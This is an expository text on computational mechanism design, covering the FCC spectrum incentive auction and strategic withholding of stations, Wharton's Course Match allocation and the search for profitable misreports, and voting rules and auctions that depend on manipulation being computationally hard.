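The auction closed in March 2017, a year after it began. Of the 175 stations that sold, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a less valuable band. The US Treasury received more than \$7 billion. The 84 MHz correspond to 14 television channels. Carriers bought 70 MHz, and the rest became available for unlicensed use.

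It is harder to say whether the FCC bought the right stations. The clock settles stations one at a time, as greedy allocation does, and can make the same mistakes. Suppose a station worth 400 interferes with two neighbours worth 300 each, which do not interfere with each other. At equal prices, the middle station leaves the auction first and stays on the air. Neither neighbour can then stay on the air, so the FCC buys both. This removes stations worth 600, when buying the middle one would have removed only 400. The FCC's scores can correct this. The middle station has twice as many interference constraints as each neighbour, so if all three reach the same number of people, its price is $\sqrt2$ times as high. The neighbours then leave when their price falls to 300. At that point the middle station's price is about 424, which is above its value, so it sells.

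Newman and colleagues compared the clock auction with VCG for 218 stations around New York, a region small enough to compute the optimum. Over 20 sets of simulated values, the clock auction bought stations worth an average of 4.8% more than those in the optimal solution, and it paid 24% less than VCG. These results are encouraging, but they rely on estimated values and assume that owners bid honestly, and nobody could compute the optimum for the whole country.

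The effect of the scores is also uncertain. In the smaller study of the same region with Milgrom and Segal, Newman and colleagues found that scoring cut payments by 31% but reduced efficiency. Without scores, the clock's loss was 5% above the minimum. The same four authors later built a second model of station values from the bids that the FCC released after the auction. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that giving lower prices to stations with small audiences slightly raised the total cost under this model but lowered it under the older one.

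The later study also criticizes the use of several stages, because a station that leaves in an early stage keeps its guaranteed place, which limits the options later. In simulations that included all the television bands, going through four stages cost 19% to 50% more than starting with the final target. The designers suggest selling to carriers first and stopping each purchase as soon as its cost exceeds the carriers' offer. In the real auction, the cost exceeded \$50 billion in the first round, but the stage went on for a month.

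The designers also concede that the real auction was not obviously strategy-proof. A station could accept a smaller payment to move to a lower band (VHF), and its best choice depended on whether that band would have room. Only 13% of bids to move to the upper part of the band succeeded. The designers defend the option because leaving it out raised costs by 23% to 32% in their simulations. But they assumed that stations chose the most profitable offer in each round, and some owners might have gained by planning ahead.

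### Owners who held back stations

Under the clock, honesty is a dominant strategy only for owners of a single station. Chains owned 1,368 of the 1,670 eligible UHF stations on which Doraszelski and colleagues based their simulations. Suppose one firm owns both Birch and Cedar. If it is honest, it sells both for 500 each and makes a profit of 600. If it keeps Birch out of the auction, Birch takes the only channel at once, and the prices for the other two stations freeze at 900. The firm then makes a profit of 800 on Cedar alone. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000, and Alder goes off the air even though it is worth more than Birch.

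The strategy works best when the firm withholds a station with a low score and a high value and sells one with a high score. In one simulated auction for Philadelphia, the firm NRJ gives up a profit of \$40.6 million by withholding a small station and earns \$51.8 million more on its other station.

To estimate the national effect, Doraszelski and colleagues drew 100 sets of station values and searched each local market for every equilibrium in which chains could withhold stations. Withholding raised payouts by 13.5% at the final target of 84 MHz and by 42.4% at the initial target of 126 MHz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as the chains, because they sold at the same higher prices.

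In reply, the designers accept that owners of several stations have no obviously dominant strategy. They note that the simulations covered one region at a time and skipped some channel checks to save computation. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that their simplifications, if anything, make the estimate too low, because the simulations leave out firms that own stations in neighbouring markets. Their model also substantially underpredicts what the FCC paid. The incentive to withhold stations is clear, but the percentages depend on estimated values and on the assumption that owners of several stations found an equilibrium.

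A small proposed rule change would have barred owners from withholding a low-scoring station without also withholding their higher-scoring ones. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, this would have cut the extra payouts by 71% to 89%, if the rule had survived legal challenges.

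## Course allocation that computes each student's choice

The FCC worked out how to fit stations into channels, but the owners still had to respond to each price. At Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, software also responds to the prices on students' behalf. About 1,700 students choose from up to 350 courses each semester, and the popular courses have too few seats. Since fall 2013, Wharton has allocated seats with a system that Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe in *Course Match*. Students report how much they value each course. The software then sets prices in artificial money and buys each student the best schedule they can afford.

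Students cannot pay for seats with real money, so the designers cannot use VCG. Without money, there is also no common unit for adding up students' values. Instead of maximizing welfare, the designers therefore aim for a fair allocation in which no group of students could all gain by trading seats.

### From bidding to reporting

Course Match replaced an auction in which students bid artificial money for individual courses. The simplest auction of this kind treats unspent artificial money as if it were real, and *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) shows how this can leave a student with no courses. Suppose Vera has 1,000 points, values four courses at 700, 200, 50 and 50, and bids those amounts. If the courses cost 900, 250, 100 and 75, she is outbid on all four. She keeps her 1,000 points, which are worth nothing outside the auction, although they could have bought the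 first and third courses.

To bid well, Vera would have had to predict the prices. Wharton's auction had several rounds, and the school advised students to study past prices and to beware of a "bubble" in the middle rounds. Under Course Match, students no longer need to do this:

1. Each student rates courses from 0 to 100, and can add a bonus or penalty of up to 200 for taking two particular courses together.
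2. Each second-year student receives 5,000 points plus a small random bonus of at most about 80. First-year students receive less.
3. The software looks for prices at which the students' best affordable schedules fit into the available seats.
4. Each student receives the best schedule they can afford at those prices.

If $u_i$ is student $i$'s reported valuation, $b_i$ their budget and $p_j$ the price of course $j$, the software solves

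$$\max_x\; u_i(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j \in x} p_j \le b_i,$$

where $x$ ranges over the schedules that the student may take. This is a demand query with a spending limit, and leftover points have no value. In a posted-price auction the buyer has to answer the query, but here the mechanism answers it from the student's report. Because it chooses after the prices are known, it never bids too little for a course or wastes points by bidding too much.

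Finding the best set of courses within a budget is NP-hard in general, and there are about 43 billion ways to choose five courses from 350. But Budish, Cachon and colleagues expect most students to be interested in only 15 to 30 courses. Choosing five from 25 gives about 53,000 combinations, which standard software handles in a fraction of a second, though finding the prices is much harder.

### Two students and four courses

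Course Match adapts an older idea called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone gets the same budget, and prices adjust until demand equals supply. If the goods are divisible, nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have bought what anyone else bought. Course seats can't be divided, so prices that make demand equal supply may not exist.

In an example from Budish, two students each want up to two of four courses, and each course has one seat. The course names here are invented.

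| | Negotiation | Pricing | Auditing | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara's value | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Uri's value | 52 | 40 | 5 | 3 |

Tara and Uri rank all the possible schedules in the same order, so with equal budgets they always choose the same one. Since no course has room for both, supply can match demand only if they choose nothing. But in equilibrium a course with an empty seat must be free, and if all four courses were free, both students would take Negotiation and Pricing.

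A tiny difference in budgets solves the problem. Suppose a lottery gives Tara 101 points and Uri 100, and the prices are 101 for Negotiation, 60 for Pricing, 40 for Auditing and 0 for Tax.

| Schedule | Price | Tara's value | Uri's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and Pricing | 161 | 95 | 92 |
| Negotiation and Auditing | 141 | 73 | 57 |
| Negotiation and Tax | 101 | 72 | 55 |
| Pricing and Auditing | 100 | 28 | 45 |
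| Pricing and Tax | 60 | 27 | 43 |
| Auditing and Tax | 40 | 5 | 8 |

Tara takes Negotiation and Tax, Uri takes Pricing and Auditing, and every seat is filled. Uri envies Tara only because of Negotiation. Without that course, he would prefer his own schedule to hers.

Budish proves that envy never goes beyond a single course if the budgets are close enough. Suppose Tara has five courses, and Uri would prefer her schedule to his own even if any one course were removed from it. Each of the five sets of four courses must then cost more than Uri's budget, or he would have bought one of them. Each course appears in four of these sets, so four times the price of Tara's schedule is more than five times Uri's budget. Her budget must therefore be over 25% larger than his. Wharton's random bonus is at most 1.6%, so one second-year student cannot envy another this much when the software gives everyone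 their best affordable schedule.

Letting Tara choose both her courses before Uri chooses any would be simpler and make honesty a dominant strategy. But she would take the two good courses and leave him with Auditing and Tax. Budish cites theorems showing that, under some further conditions, only mechanisms of this kind are both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful.

### How far demand can miss supply

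With more students and courses, slightly unequal budgets may not be enough for demand to match supply exactly. Budish therefore also allows a small error. If $z_j$ is the number of students who want course $j$ minus the number of seats, the error is $\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}$, where empty seats in free courses do not count. He proves that with $M$ courses and at most $k$ courses per student, some list of prices always keeps the error to at most

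$$\frac{\sqrt{2kM}}{2}.$$

The difficulty is that demand can jump. If everyone has 1,000 points and the price of a popular schedule rises from 999 to 1,001, all the students who wanted it may switch at once. If the budgets are instead 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, only the student with 1,000 points has to switch. With tiny further adjustments, at most $M$ switches can happen at the same list of prices.

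A fixed-point theorem then shows that at some list of prices, a weighted average of the demands at nearby prices matches supply. Students cannot take an average of two schedules, so each has to end up on one side of their switch. Each switch replaces at most $k$ courses with $k$ others, which moves demand by a distance of at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The possible demands are like the corners of a box with up to $M$ sides of this length. Some corner is always within half the longest diagonal of the target, which gives the bound.

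The bound does not grow with the number of students or seats. At Harvard Business School, which has 50 courses, five per student, and allocates about 4,500 seats a semester, the bound is about 11. That would allow an error of 11 seats in one course or three seats in each of 13 courses. Budish also constructs examples in which no prices do better than the bound, but these require unusual preferences. On real preferences from Harvard, the error was six seats, according to slides by Budish (2010), also titled *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*.

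### Searching for prices

The fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist but not how to find them. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2013) proves that finding an equilibrium within Budish's bound is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding one with a better guarantee is NP-complete.

The PPAD result holds even if a computer could find every student's best schedule instantly, so the difficulty lies in coordinating the students' choices through prices. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that the problem remains hard even if budgets can differ by a small fixed percentage. Hugely unequal budgets make the problem easy, because students can choose whole schedules in order from richest to poorest, but that brings back the unfairness.

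Course Match searches for prices with a method that is not guaranteed to succeed. It starts from random prices, computes every student's best schedule and counts the students in each course. It then tries about 50 nearby price lists. Some change all the prices in proportion to excess demand, and others change only one or a few. The search moves to the best list that leads to a new allocation, even if the error gets worse, and starts again elsewhere after five steps without improvement. Accepting worse prices matters, because over 95% of the searches for spring 2014 accepted them on the way to their best result.

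For that semester, seven servers ran for 48 hours, tested 2 million price lists and solved 4.5 billion schedule problems. With whole-number prices up to 5,000, there are about $10^{1,300}$ possible lists, but the average search got below the theoretical bound, a squared error of 1,404, after 21 steps. The best list had a squared error of 51.

Wharton cannot put more students in a room than it holds, so two further stages deal with the remaining error. The software first raises the prices of overfull courses until everyone fits. This leaves empty seats in popular courses, so the software then goes through the students and lets each spend up to 10% more on open seats. In the best solution, 13 seats in courses with a positive price stayed empty, and they made up 0.02% of the value of all seats at those prices. After late changes to the courses, Wharton had to rerun the search in less time, and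 the loss was 0.07%.

The PPAD result concerns the worst case, which evidently did not arise with Wharton's students. A failed search would also be easy to notice, because the software can count the students in each course before anyone sees a schedule.

### What changed for students

Budish, Cachon and colleagues compare the first year of Course Match with the last year of the auction. Each survey figure is the share of students who gave one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale.

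| Measure | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Satisfied with own schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Considered the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |
| Considered the registration system effective | 24% | 53% |

These improvements are large, but the two years involve different students and there was no control group. The auction's effectiveness score had also fallen from 43% in 2010 to 24% in its last year, so part of the gain may be a recovery from an unusually bad year. Course Match still scored ten percentage points higher than the auction did in 2010, which is the cleaner comparison.

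### Can students report what they want?

Course Match can compute a student's best schedule only if the ratings are right. Suppose Vera's real values for Negotiation, Pricing, Auditing and Tax are 80, 60, 50 and 10. She prefers Pricing and Auditing, worth 110, to Negotiation and Tax, worth 90. If she rates the courses 100, 60, 30 and 10, she has them in the right order, but Pricing and Auditing now total 90, while Negotiation and Tax total 110. If she can afford either schedule, the software buys Negotiation and Tax, the one she likes less.

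The reporting form limits these errors by showing students their top schedules in order, so they can correct ratings that produce a strange ranking. It cannot express every preference, because students can adjust the value of pairs of courses but not of larger groups. The designers decided that the extra detail was not worth the complexity.

*Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* describes a laboratory test of the mechanism that Budish and Kessler ran before Wharton adopted it. Participants reported their preferences and then chose between schedules in a series of pairs. These choices let the experimenters check the outcome without relying on the reports. Participants tended to prefer the schedules they got from Budish's mechanism to those they got from the auction, and they envied one another less with Budish's mechanism.

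Mistakes in the reports still did meaningful harm. Participants found it harder to say how much they liked a course than to rank courses, and Vera's mistake was of this kind. In the experiment, the new mechanism did better than the auction despite these mistakes.

In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) try to correct the errors with a method similar to the experimenters' check. After filling in the usual form, students answer questions about which of two schedules they prefer, and a machine learning system selects each new question for the individual student. Vera could correct her report by choosing between the two schedules above, without rating anything. In simulations based on real data, ten questions per student raised average utility by 7% to 11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%. These gains depend on the simulated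 students making mistakes like those of real students, so a field trial would be a stronger test.

### Looking for profitable lies

Students might also misreport on purpose. Honest reporting is optimal for a student who cannot affect prices, because the software then buys the best schedule within a fixed budget. Budish calls this property "strategyproof in a large market". In a real school, each report has some effect on prices, so the mechanism is not exactly strategyproof.

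The theorem showing that the effect vanishes in large markets has little bearing on actual schools. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, point out that it requires far more students than there are possible rankings of schedules. With 50 courses and five per schedule, the number of rankings has about 12 million digits. They therefore used a computer to search for profitable lies, which required a much faster way to find prices.

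The algorithm always adjusts all prices together. At each step, it also searches for tiny changes to the students' budgets that bring demand closer to supply. On every real problem tested, it found prices with no error, so the two repair stages were unnecessary. The largest problem took under an hour on an ordinary laptop.

Adjusting budgets is risky because a student's report can now influence their budget. The first safeguard was a rule that no student may envy anyone with a lower random starting budget, but the search found a way to exploit it. Suppose Wanda and Yusuf both want the last seat in a programming course. Wanda likes an independent research project even more, which is free and open to everyone. Yusuf's second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full, so the algorithm gives him the programming seat to avoid overfilling economics. Wanda gets only her project. She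 prefers it to Yusuf's schedule, so the rule does not protect her.

If Wanda claims to value the project less than the programming course, she appears to envy Yusuf. If her starting budget is higher than his, the algorithm may no longer favour him, and she has a better chance of getting the seat. She risks nothing, because she can have the project anyway. The researchers had worked on the mechanism for over a year without predicting this trick. They then strengthened the rule so that it compares Wanda's schedule with Yusuf's courses plus any free ones. Wanda truly prefers the programming course and the project together to the project alone, so the new rule protects her without her having to lie.

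The search tested the rules by raising or lowering one course rating at a time and keeping changes that seemed to help. It then checked each promising lie in many further runs. For comparison, the researchers also tested Harvard Business School's system, in which students take turns receiving one course each. Earlier work had shown that students could manipulate it. The table shows how many profitable lies the search found when a student knew everyone else's report but not the random budgets or order of turns.

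| School | Harvard's system | No envy rule | First envy rule | Stronger envy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 students | 66 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| About 500 students, Ivy League | 107 | 21 | 15 | 1 |
| About 500 students, other | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the Ivy League school, the lies raised utility by an average of 13.5% without an envy rule and 8.5% with the first one. Under the stronger rule, the two remaining lies raised it by 0.04% or less.

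Nisan and Ronen asked whether a player with limited knowledge could find anything better than honesty in their second-chance mechanism, and this study tests a version of that question empirically. The results are encouraging, especially since the simulated students knew more about the others than real students would. But real students might think of lies that involve several courses at once, or share tricks. The study also treated the submitted ratings as the students' real preferences, and it did not test the original Course Match algorithm, which was too slow for so many runs. The researchers suspect that some lies could work with that algorithm too.

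The company Cognomos now sells a variant of the new algorithm as part of its course allocation product, and two of the study's five authors are founding directors of the company. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several business schools have replaced bidding with Budish's mechanism. For these schools, computing the prices is no longer the main obstacle. Honest mistakes in the ratings probably hurt students more than the lies that the search could still find.

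## Voting rules and auctions that rely on manipulation being hard

Researchers tested course allocation for profitable lies so that they could change the rules to remove them. Other designers leave such lies possible and hope that players cannot find them. This idea comes from voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that any voting rule that picks a single winner, and under which at least three candidates can win, is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. A rule is open to manipulation if, in some election, a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

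Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) that a voting rule might be safe from manipulation in practice if finding a false ranking that benefits the voter is NP-hard.

### An easy rule and a hard one

Under the Borda count with four candidates, each ballot gives 3 points to the first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose Zoe and three others are choosing a city for a conference. She prefers Athens, then Berlin, Cairo and Delhi, while two of the others rank Berlin first.

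| | Athens | Berlin | Cairo | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other three voters | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total if Zoe is honest | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total if Zoe ranks Athens, Delhi, Cairo, Berlin | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Zoe can find the false ranking with a greedy method. She puts Athens first, then fills each place in order with any city that still lets Athens win outright. In second place, Berlin would reach 9 points and Cairo 8, so only Delhi fits. In third place, Berlin would tie with Athens, so she puts Cairo third and Berlin last.

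Bartholdi and colleagues prove that this method never misses a winning ballot. Suppose the method gets stuck although some other ballot would make Athens win. Take the unplaced city that the other ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced cities below it, so the city gets at least as many points there as it would in the next free place on Zoe's ballot. Athens still wins with the other ballot, so the method could have put the city in that free place without stopping Athens from winning, which means it was not stuck. With 20 candidates, the method needs at most 400 checks, although there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible ballots.

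The method also works for Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by pairwise majority wins minus losses. Chess federations use similar scores and break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each player defeated. Copeland's rule with this tie-break is called second-order Copeland, and manipulating it is NP-complete even for a voter who knows every other ballot. With the tie-break, moving a candidate up can also help the rivals who defeated that candidate.

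The proof turns a logical formula into an election. Each variable becomes a pair of candidates tied with each other, so Zoe's ballot decides which of them wins. Each clause becomes a rival who has defeated three of these candidates. The rival catches up with Zoe's favourite only if all three win their own contests, so Zoe has to ensure that at least one candidate in every group of three loses. If losing stands for "true", this is the same as satisfying every clause.

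Bartholdi and Orlin later showed that manipulation is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) describes a way to make even Borda hard to manipulate. The organizer first pairs up the candidates, and only the majority winner of each pair enters the main election. Manipulation is NP-hard if the organizer announces the pairs before the vote. If the organizer draws them afterwards, manipulation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

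All these results need the number of candidates to grow. With four candidates, Zoe could simply try all 24 ballots.

### Auctions in which a profitable lie is hard to find

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, apply the idea to auctions that combine VCG payments with an approximate allocation algorithm. Their bidder knows all the other bids and wants to gain only a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, smaller than the difference between any two bid amounts. They prove that finding a lie that achieves this is NP-hard if the algorithm runs in polynomial time and meets two conditions whenever each bidder wants a single bundle:

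1. It never rejects a bid that still fits alongside the winning ones, and never gives bidders items they did not ask for.
2. No single bid is higher than the total of the winning bids.

A seller can adapt any algorithm to meet these conditions by adding rejected bids that still fit, and by switching to the highest single bid if it beats the whole allocation. Neither change lowers welfare, so the auction keeps the algorithm's approximation guarantee. For example, the greedy rule that ranks bids by their value divided by the square root of the bundle's size would still guarantee $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimum when bidders are honest.

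A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an algorithm accepts the highest bids first. One bidder offers 10 for two items together, and two others each offer 7 for a different one of those items. The algorithm accepts the bid of 10, although the two bids of 7 would bring in 14. Now suppose each of these bidders also needs an extra item that nobody else wants. Zoe then joins the auction and values the two original items together at 13.5.

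| Zoe's bid | Other bidders' value with Zoe | Other bidders' value without Zoe | Zoe's payment | Zoe's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 for the two original items (honest) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 11 for the first bidder's extra item | 14 | 10 | −4 | 4 |

The extra item is useless to Zoe, but by winning it she blocks the bid of 10, and the algorithm then accepts both bids of 7. The VCG formula pays her 4 for this. To find the lie, she had to notice that the algorithm had missed an allocation worth 14. In general, if we replace her two items with the whole stock, worth $K - \varepsilon$ to her, she can gain $\varepsilon$ only if the other bids can total $K$. A program that always found such lies would therefore solve the seller's NP-hard problem.

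Sanghvi and Parkes also prove that it is NP-hard to profit from bidding under false names in exact VCG, even with only two bidders. But exact VCG requires the seller to find an optimal allocation, which is also NP-hard.

Both results assume that bidders who find no profitable lie bid honestly. Sanghvi and Parkes wanted to prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for any bidder limited to polynomial time, but worst-case hardness does not imply this.

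### An argument against the revelation principle

Designers usually consider only truthful mechanisms because of the revelation principle. A truthful mechanism can achieve whatever another mechanism achieves when players choose optimal strategies, by asking players for their real preferences and playing those strategies for them. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, argue that a manipulable mechanism may do better if players cannot find their optimal strategies.

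Othman and Sandholm's *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* retells the construction with a manager who needs a team of $k$ people. The manager gets a utility of 1 from any team in which no two members are friends. The manager may also want one particular team, which would add 3 to the manager's utility. A personnel director gets 2 from any team in which at least two members are friends. Only the manager's preferences are private. The manager is equally likely to want each possible team or none in particular, and the designer cannot use payments or lotteries.

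The best truthful mechanism gives the manager any team they ask for. If the manager has no particular team in mind, it has to pick a team in which no two members are friends whenever one exists, because the manager would otherwise pretend to want such a team. The designer could prevent this lie by refusing some requests, but refusing a manager who really wants the team would lower welfare by at least 2, and the designer could gain at most 1. The mechanism therefore has to find $k$ mutual strangers, which is NP-hard.

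The manipulable mechanism also grants every request, but if the manager doesn't ask for a particular team, it picks one with friends in it. This takes almost no computation. Suppose a team without friends exists.

| Manager | Welfare, best truthful mechanism | Welfare, manipulable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a particular team | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Has none in mind and finds a team without friends | 1 | 1 |
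| Has none in mind and finds no such team | 1 | 2 |

A manager with unlimited computing power lowers welfare only to the level of the truthful mechanism, and welfare stays higher if the manager cannot solve the puzzle. Wrong guesses do no harm either, because a manager who names a team with friends gets that team, and welfare is still 2.

This last feature matters because players who fail to find their best lie may tell a different lie instead of the truth, as Othman and Sandholm point out. They prove that a mechanism cannot benefit from every such failure if some player has two possible types whose best lies lead to different outcomes. Suppose the first type's best lie leads to outcome A and the second's leads to B. If the first type mistakenly tells the second type's lie, the mechanism benefits only if the designer prefers B to A. The player does not gain from the mistake, so B must be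 better than A for everyone else and for the designer's other aims. Swapping the types shows that A must be better than B for them, which is a contradiction. The manager example avoids this problem because only a manager with no particular team in mind has a reason to lie.

O'Connell and Stearns (2002), in *Polynomial Time Mechanisms for Collective Decision Making*, give a version of the revelation principle for players who reach an equilibrium with polynomial-time strategies. A truthful polynomial-time mechanism can then do equally well, so a manipulable mechanism can do better only when players fail to find their best response. Conitzer accepts that such players may later regret their choice, but sees nothing wrong with that if the overall result is better.

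### Typical elections are easy to manipulate

Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their result covers only the worst case, and that effective rules of thumb for manipulators would weaken their idea of using hardness to deter manipulation. Nisan and Ronen raised the same objection to hard-to-manipulate auctions and proposed letting bidders submit appeals instead.

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested STV on millions of elections and found that in almost all of them it was easy to compute whether a voter could manipulate the result. With 128 candidates and 128 random ballots, Walsh's program took three minutes on average to find a successful manipulation or prove that none existed. It explored about 159,000 possibilities, while the worst-case bound for an earlier algorithm is over $10^{26}$. Elections based on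 real votes, by NASA scientists choosing a spacecraft's trajectory and by a university hiring committee, were easy too. The search took longest when there were many voters and many candidates, but a single voter then had very little chance of changing the result.

Conitzer gives a simple method that works for many rules. The manipulator runs the rule with an arbitrary ballot and notes the winner, then, for each other candidate, tries a ballot that ranks that candidate first and the original winner last. This finds every candidate the manipulator can make win, provided there are exactly two and ranking a candidate first does not hurt that candidate. In simulations with three candidates and many voters, at least 70% of manipulable elections met both conditions under every common rule tested, and the share approached 100% for most rules. The method runs the rule once per candidate, so it is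 fast whenever counting the votes is fast.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) also study manipulation by guesswork in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. They assume that all ballots are equally likely and that a random voter submits a random false ballot. With three candidates and $n$ voters, the chance that this helps the voter is at least of order $1/n$, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always ignores one candidate. Since a voter ranking three candidates has only six ballots to try, the theorem is useful for showing how often false ballots help rather than how easy they are to find.

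For $m \ge 4$ candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved that a small random change to one ballot succeeds with probability at least

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{10^9\, n^4\, m^{34}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of results one would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship. The rule must treat all candidates alike. With ten voters and ten candidates, the bound is $\epsilon^2/10^{47}$, whereas a computer could try all 3.6 million ballots. The theorem rules out an exponentially small chance of success, but Walsh's experiments are much better evidence that manipulation is easy in practice.

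### Average-case and information barriers

Defenders of the approach can reply, as Friedgut and colleagues point out, that real votes are not uniformly random, that a rule might treat candidates differently, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation easily. A rule that was hard to manipulate in nearly all elections would answer the objection completely. Bartholdi and colleagues compared this to cryptography, where a code must be dependably hard to break, but thought that proving this kind of hardness was beyond the complexity theory of their time. Conitzer reports that several later attempts to design a rule that is usually hard to manipulate failed. A rule could meet the requirement artificially by counting a ballot only if it included the solution to a hard factoring problem, but nobody would want to use such a rule.

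Lack of information may be a better barrier to manipulation. Zoe knew exactly how many points each city had, but voters in a large election don't have that information. Conitzer proves that if a voter knows only the probabilities of the other voters' ballots, manipulating Borda or STV is NP-hard even with three candidates. This is again a worst-case result, and its proof uses groups of voters whose ballots always match.

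*Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* used neural networks to test whether limited information prevents manipulation. According to *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), the elections had up to six candidates and 21 voters, and the networks were given only the majority winner between each pair of candidates. Large enough networks still manipulated every rule profitably, although Split Cycle, a rule based on pairwise majorities, was more resistant than Borda. Because the elections were small, the results apply more to committees than to national votes.

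### Players who are more capable than expected

A rule that relies on players' limited computing ability can fail as soon as one of them gets a better program. On the largest elections in Walsh's comparison, the new program was 37 times as fast as the previous one on the same computer. Once someone has written such a program, others can copy it. The organizer may not notice the manipulation, because a false ballot looks like an honest one.

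Designs that tolerate players' computational limits without relying on them do not have this weakness. At posted prices, a buyer who can solve the NP-hard problem takes the best bundle, and doing so also follows the advice, so the welfare guarantee still holds. Conitzer and Sandholm's mechanism is unusual because it benefits when the manager is computationally limited but is no worse than the best truthful mechanism when the manager is not.

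The damage from manipulation also depends on the setting. In a VCG-based auction, a bidder who lies while everyone else bids honestly can gain only by raising welfare, whereas a voter who lies in an election can gain while making every other voter worse off. Zoe's false ballot moved the conference away from the city that two of the other three voters ranked first.

Election designers have fewer alternatives, however. Conitzer describes a rule that draws two candidates at random and elects whichever one a majority prefers. Every voter then does best by voting honestly, but with ten candidates, a candidate who would beat each of the others wins only 20% of the time. An organizer who finds that unacceptable may reasonably prefer a rule that is sometimes hard to manipulate to one that is always easy to manipulate, provided nothing else depends on the voters being honest.
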